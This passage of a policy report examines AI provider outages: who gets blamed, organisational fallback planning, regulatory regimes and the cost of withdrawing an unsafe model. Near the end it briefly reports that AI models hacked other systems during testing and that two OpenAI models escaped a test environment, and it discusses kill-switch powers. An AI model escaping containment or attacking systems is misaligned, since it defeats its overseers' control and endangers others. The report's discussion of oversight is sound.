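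The other cases mostly count against the crumple zone idea. CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare described faulty software and missing checks and did not single out an engineer. After the flight halt of November 2026, Sean Duffy blamed a contractor, L3Harris, for a failure that spread because of the FAA's fragile network. This resembles a crumple zone, except that the blame fell on a company instead of a worker.

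These examples come from inquiries and public statements, which record formal blame. These sources rarely mention a passenger shouting at a gate agent over the outage caused by CrowdStrike's file, or a customer swearing at a bank's call centre staff because AWS is down. Front-line staff may therefore have faced a good deal of anger that the cases do not show.

The experimental results are also mixed. Jurors shifted blame for an AI system's fault to its user, and participants judged a human more harshly than a machine for the same act, both as Elish's crumple zone idea predicts. But people blamed an innocent user less than the AI system, and even less once they knew that a developer had been careless. The nearest person may therefore take the blame only until someone points to the company behind the system.

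In future, the staff most at risk of blame may be those who approve repairs that AI systems propose. Amit Shah had these people in mind when discussing the November outages. If such a repair stops a bank's services, the approver will have had the formal authority to refuse it but little means of knowing that they should.

### Why stories about one faulty product may not carry over

Participants in these experiments usually know who did what because they read it in the story. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution to reduce ambiguity. In a real outage, people have to work that out, sometimes for weeks, and they often suspect the wrong company first. Halifax's customers in October 2025 could not weigh AWS's share of the blame against the bank's because the bank's message did not mention AWS. Experiments that identify who was at fault leave out the stage at which much of the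 misplaced blame occurs.

In both the experiments and the cases, people blamed one party less once they learnt that another was involved. Participants blamed the user less when they learnt about the developer, and blame moved from apps to AWS when the news named AWS. Companies therefore have a reason to name their suppliers quickly, and suppliers have a reason to prefer staying little known. Naming a supplier may also let a company avoid blame it deserves, as Alaska Airlines perhaps did by naming Azure.

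Asking people whether they would buy from a brand again also makes less sense in a chain of suppliers. A stranded passenger has never bought anything from CrowdStrike, and the airline that has would find it difficult to stop. This probably explains the sharpest conflict between the cases and the experiments. People think much less of an organisation they hold responsible, according to Ma and Zhan, yet CrowdStrike published an account of its own preventable mistakes and lost few customers.

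Finally, in a story about one failed product, its rivals still work, so readers can imagine switching. In a correlated outage, the rivals may be down too. Some people may then conclude that no single company is to blame, while others may suspect an attack, as many American voters did in November 2026. Researchers could test which reaction is more common by describing several failures at once, revealing the suppliers one at a time, and asking participants at each step whom they blame.

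## Preparing for the loss of an AI provider

Most AI outages so far have ended within hours, and most users could wait. A hospital or benefits office that relied on AI for its daily work would have more trouble, especially if its provider stayed down for two days and the obvious substitute failed too. Much of what it would need, such as staff who can still do the work by hand, takes months to arrange.

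This reliance is easiest to see in banks, because regulators ask them about it. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In Britain, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that financial firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Most relied on contracts and the suppliers' assurances, which makes it hard for them to choose an independent backup.

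### How losing a model differs from losing a cloud

A company whose cloud fails still has its software and needs somewhere else to run it. If its AI model fails, the company loses the system that read its documents or drafted its decisions, and it may have no current instructions for doing that work by hand, because written procedures go out of date once staff stop using them. Some tasks never had a manual version. For example, an office that began answering letters in thirty languages because AI made translation cheap has no translators to call back.

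People can also lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool for other examinations, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The drop is large for so short a period, but the study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. The tool only marked suspicious areas on a screen, and people who hand over a whole task may lose the skill faster or never acquire it, like the South Korean student who had never finished a coding assignment without ChatGPT.

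Unlike a backup database, which should return the same answers as the original, a replacement AI model can classify the same case differently without either model being faulty. Suppose a hospital's usual model marks 5 per cent of scans as urgent and the substitute marks 15 per cent. Radiologists would then have three times as many urgent scans to read, and the patients who most needed attention could wait longer. A hospital can discover such a difference by running both models on old scans before an outage, while both are still available.

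AI agents can also stop halfway through a task. An agent might pay a claim and fail before recording the payment, so someone pays it again. Programmers deal with this risk in ordinary software by logging every step and making steps safe to repeat. This is harder with an agent because it chooses its steps as it goes, so staff also need a record of what it was about to do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in the speech The Brussels Times covered that most uses of AI in finance still involve limited autonomy, but agents are beginning to take on more discretion.

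### Two days in a benefits office

This example uses invented numbers. A benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day. An AI model reads the documents, picks out urgent cases and drafts decisions, which 50 caseworkers check. Each caseworker works 7.5 hours and completes 40 claims a day, so the office just keeps up. Without AI, a caseworker needs 30 minutes per claim. A tenth of claims are urgent because the applicant has no money for food or rent.

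The provider fails overnight and leaves 60 of the previous day's claims half-finished. Staff need half an hour per claim to find out what the agent did and finish the work. They also spend three minutes on every new claim checking whether it is urgent.

| Staff hours | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 375 | 375 |
| Completing half-finished claims | 30 | 0 |
| Sorting 2,000 new claims | 100 | 100 |
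| Left for decisions | 245 | 275 |
| New claims decided | 490 | 550 |

Over the two days the office decides 1,040 of its 4,000 new claims, including all 400 urgent ones. If the staff had taken claims in order of arrival instead of sorting them, they would have decided 1,440, but only about 144 of the urgent ones. A short written rule for recognising urgent claims would therefore help about 256 more people in serious need, but it would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

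When the AI service returns, 2,960 claims are waiting. The office has no spare capacity, because it employs only as many people as it needs when the AI is working. If overtime raises output by 10 per cent, staff clear 200 extra claims a day and need about 15 working days to catch up, so a two-day outage causes three weeks of delays. Employing more caseworkers would shorten the delays, but an office that adopted AI to save on staff is unlikely to do that.

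### What to arrange beforehand

An organisation preparing for such an outage first has to know which of its tasks would stop, including those that depend on AI through another company's software, where the contract may not mention the model. It can then choose the few tasks that must continue and write instructions for them that staff can read without the AI service or the cloud it runs on.

The choices differ by organisation. A bank that loses the model that checks payments for fraud must either hold payments or let them through unchecked. It could decide in advance to release small payments to people the customer has paid before and hold the rest. A hospital could go back to reading scans in the order of urgency the referring doctor gives, provided the request form still asks how urgent the scan is. A government office needs a way to tell the public which services have stopped and where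 to go in person.

Organisations should also monitor the service themselves. Optus learnt from an ambulance service that emergency calls were failing, and users can notice an AI outage before the provider's status page shows it. Sending the model a few test cases with known answers every few minutes would reveal an outage quickly, and might also reveal that a model is still responding but has started to give bad answers.

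An organization also has to decide how long to wait before switching to a substitute. Most outages end within hours, so switching immediately could cause more errors than waiting. Setting a deadline for each task in advance, perhaps minutes for fraud checks and a day for routine letters, saves staff from arguing about when to switch while the provider is promising a fix soon.

Practice is the only part of preparation that maintains staff skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because constant use of the autopilot can weaken their flying skills. In the benefits office, each caseworker could process five claims a month without AI for practice. At about 19 extra minutes per claim, this would take roughly 1 per cent of staff time. It would also keep the instructions current, because staff would notice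 when a step no longer worked.

Exercises that involve many organisations are rarer, although only they can show whether everyone's plan relies on the same substitute. The banking trade body UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption that hits many firms at once. In *From Code to Concrete*, infrastructure specialist Bob Kolasky also calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that one failed component does not bring down the rest.

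### Direct oversight in Britain and the EU

Governments have several ways to require such preparation, or at least to find out who depends on whom. The table gives the status of each measure at the start of December 2026.

| Instrument | State | What it offers in an AI outage |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third party regime | Nine suppliers to the financial industry designated | Tests and incident reports from designated suppliers; no specialist AI developer yet |
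| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | 19 suppliers designated | Inspections and recommendations; no specialist AI developer yet |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Reports of serious incidents, which most outages are not |
| US critical infrastructure designation for AI | Proposed | A lead agency and shared information |
| US cyber and AI review board | Bipartisan bill | Possible investigations after the event |
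| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bipartisan bill | Power to order a model suspended |

Britain designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They joined four cloud companies that regulators have overseen since July. One of the four, Google, makes its own AI models and the others sell access to models, so regulators may already oversee some AI services through them. But the regulators' powers cover only specific services whose failure could threaten the financial system.

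Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the regime's requirements as scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and phased incident reports to regulators and affected firms. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) also describes a duty to communicate promptly with customers during major incidents. If a similar duty had covered Anthropic on 3 September, its banking customers might have learnt whether a fault in Memphis had stopped Claude, and therefore whether Grok could serve as a backup.

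The Treasury took eighteen months to use these powers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud companies. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The committee had also criticised the Bank of England, whose deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the Bank was not taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

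After the July designations, Hillier spoke more cautiously, saying that "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. The law firm HSF Kramer's guide, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), also quotes the Treasury's intention to designate only a small number of suppliers. It describes an independent review for the FCA that forecasts much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require financial firms to report operational incidents and their important suppliers, which should show regulators which AI developers have become hard to replace.

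EU officials have been more open about what comes next. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 19 designated companies, but that AI companies have expressed interest in joining them. These companies may hope that oversight will reassure banks, even though the British Treasury insists that designation implies no judgement of a supplier's reliability.

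Direct oversight has limits that designating more suppliers would not remove. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report on failures in the EU's financial technology. If suppliers cause a third of failures, even perfect supervision of suppliers would leave the other two-thirds. Both regimes also cover only finance. A hospital may benefit when a cloud company repairs a weakness that bank regulators found, but nobody has to tell the hospital about it. Nor can any regulator supply a working model when the usual one is down. The most useful thing regulators can obtain is probably information about shared data centres and networks, which individual customers have little power to demand.

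### When an outage counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report these incidents. The EU has since changed some of the Act's deadlines, as Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes.

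An outage that ends after two days would probably not meet the test for infrastructure, however disruptive it was, because service comes back. It would count if someone died as an indirect result and the loss of service qualifies as a malfunction, but someone would have to link the death to the outage. After the Spanish blackout, officials attributed far fewer deaths to the power cut than researchers later estimated. A provider whose model had failed would find such deaths much harder to notice, since it seldom knows which patients its customers are treating.

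The definition suits a law about the safety of AI products better than one about continuity of service. To learn about outages, regulators would need a reporting threshold based on how many customers lose service and for how long, like those telecommunications regulators use.

### The American debate

In the United States, the main proposal is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and information technology. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for this using four tests from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The sector's assets must serve a common function, and their disruption must do debilitating harm to security, the economy or public health. Existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

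The test of debilitating harm is the hardest to pass for outages. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that an office would stop without it. Three large chatbots failed together in September 2026 without any reports of debilitating harm. ARI's case rests more on the risk that attackers could steal or corrupt a model, and on the small number of companies that build the models other industries use. Reliance on so few companies is also a concern when outages are accidental.

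Designation would give one agency the job of mapping the sector and sharing warnings. It would require fairly little by itself, which is presumably why ARI also asks Congress to let the government set security standards. Critics can reasonably object that data centres and software already belong to the information technology sector, so a new sector could mean more meetings but no new obligations. The case for designation will get stronger as AI takes over work that people cannot quickly resume.

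In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to install in the 1990s and have struggled to secure ever since. They write that an AI error at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one in the control system of an electric or water utility could cut off supplies. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so failures can spread from AI to these services or from them to AI. They want operators to adopt resilience measures now, while money is flowing into AI and before changing course becomes too expensive. The comparison with the 1990s supports acting early, but it is less helpful for deciding which AI systems to restrict, because utilities gained a great deal from their internet connections and few would give them up.

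The United States has no standing body to investigate outages. President Joe Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and a Senate committee chairman compared its role at a hearing to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In its third and last report, the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed Microsoft for security failures that let Chinese hackers read officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

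A bipartisan bill would create a board to review both cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the bill in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November, during that month's outages, along with proposed safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies. To be useful after an outage, a board would have to investigate accidents as well as intrusions. It would also need the power to demand records, which the old board lacked. With that power, it could settle questions such as why Claude failed on 3 September. A board created by law would also be harder for the next administration to abolish.

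The prospects for these measures are uncertain. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), Democrats want new security rules after AI models hacked other systems during testing, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Neither complaint is mainly about outages, so any resulting law might do little for a hospital whose provider is down.

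### More competitors, second providers and local models

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants to reduce dependence on a few companies rather than supervise it. In *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), it argues for stronger antitrust enforcement and for interoperability requirements, which would make companies' services work together so that customers could switch between them. Mir compares losing a vital service through an error to a government-ordered internet shutdown, because both cut people off.

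Interoperability would make it easier to switch AI providers, because software could send the same request to any of them. The models would still behave differently, so customers would have to test each one. Antitrust cases often take years, and additional AI companies would not be independent of each other if they rented the same computers, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI do in Memphis. Timothy Edgar, a former national security official in the Obama administration, told CyberScoop that having a few big cloud companies was not necessarily bad and that their size had "real advantages", including access to good security tools. But Edgar also thought the government had to hold them accountable. More competition in AI may be justified by its effects on prices or political power, but it is a slow and indirect way to protect against outages.

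A contract with a second provider can be in place within weeks. It removes most downtime as long as the two companies don't share a weakness, but it costs money to retest the substitute each time either company changes its model. A single customer also can't see whether so many others plan to switch to the same provider that it would be overloaded. Suppose two providers each carry 100 units of traffic and have capacity for 120. If one fails and 30 per cent of its traffic moves to the other, demand there reaches 130, which exceeds its capacity. A plan that would work for one hospital can therefore fail when every hospital has it. Hospitals could pay for reserved capacity, or governments could agree with providers beforehand that emergency services get priority.

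An organisation that can run an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to queue for another provider's capacity during an outage. The model keeps working when the provider or the internet connection fails, though not when the building loses power. The organisation has to buy suitable hardware that may stand idle for most of the year, keep the software secure, and accept that the model may be less capable than its usual one. A weaker model may be good enough for a narrow task such as sorting claims by urgency. Few small hospitals or councils have the staff to maintain such a model, so a shared regional service might suit them better, provided it doesn't run in the same data centre as the services it would replace.

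Manual work is the cheapest fallback and the least likely to fail for the same reason as the AI, but it has the lowest capacity. The benefits office could decide about a quarter of its claims by hand, which protected the people in most need, but it could not have kept this up for a month. Most organisations would do best to prepare manual procedures for urgent work first, then pay for a second model only where a few hours of delay would do serious harm.

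### South Korea's two fires

South Korea offers a partial test of whether rules made after one outage prevent the next. On 15 October 2022 a battery fire at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, led to a power cut that shut down servers belonging to Kakao, whose messaging app KakaoTalk is used by nearly everyone in the country. Kakao's taxi-booking, map and payment services also went down, and the company needed more than five days to restore everything. One of its two chief executives resigned. The science ministry found that Kakao had standby servers elsewhere but had kept the tools for switching to them only in Pangyo. Naver, a rival with servers in the same building, recovered much faster.

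In December 2022 the National Assembly amended the law to include large data centres and the biggest online services in national disaster planning, and to require them to protect and duplicate important systems. KakaoTalk still failed three times in May 2024, but for much shorter periods, and the ministry told the company to improve how it tested updates. The law was unlikely to prevent software mistakes. There has been no similar fire since, so it is unclear whether the law fixed the weakness that made the 2022 outage so long.

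The next major failure was at the government's own data centre in Daejeon, where batteries caught fire on 26 September 2025 while workers were preparing to move them. Officials shut down 647 systems and later counted 709 affected systems, including those for postal banking and digital identity cards. People had to apply for some documents in person. The fire also destroyed an online drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files that were not backed up elsewhere.

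The 2022 fire had shown officials the danger of keeping batteries close to servers, but the new duties applied to private companies. Soon after that fire, the head of the agency that runs the Daejeon centre said the agency could recover from a disaster there within three hours. The government had planned a dedicated backup centre in Gongju for years but had still not brought it into full service.

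The Daejeon fire is poor evidence that the Kakao law failed, because the law did not cover the building that burned. But it does show how narrowly a government can apply a lesson. Britain and the EU could make the same mistake if they supervise the AI providers that banks use and leave hospitals and benefits offices to prepare for outages on their own.

### Dependence and the withdrawal of an unsafe model

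A provider or a government may also need to stop a model on purpose. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

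If officials ordered a model withdrawn, its customers would face an outage. UK Finance warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. As an economy becomes more dependent on a model, withdrawing it does more harm, so officials will want to be more certain that it is dangerous before they act.

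Greater dependence on an AI provider makes a shutdown harder to justify. Suppose a suspected flaw would do 100 units of harm if real, and a shutdown would prevent all of it. If the shutdown does 1 unit of harm, it is worth ordering when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1 per cent. If dependence raises the harm from the shutdown to 20 units, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. Evidence of a hidden flaw may not be that strong until the flaw has done damage.

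Users can also press for a model's return. After they protested the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had not withdrawn the model in an emergency, so the case shows only that a company will listen to such pressure when it thinks the stakes are low.

Suspending a flawed model is easier when the flaw affects only the newest version, because the provider can move customers back to an older one. It is hardest when related models share the flaw, or when customers have abandoned every other way of working. Manual procedures and tested substitutes reduce the disruption from a deliberate shutdown as well as from an accidental one. Local open-weight models would keep a hospital running if its provider had to suspend a model, but if the local model turned out to be the dangerous one, nobody could recall all the copies.
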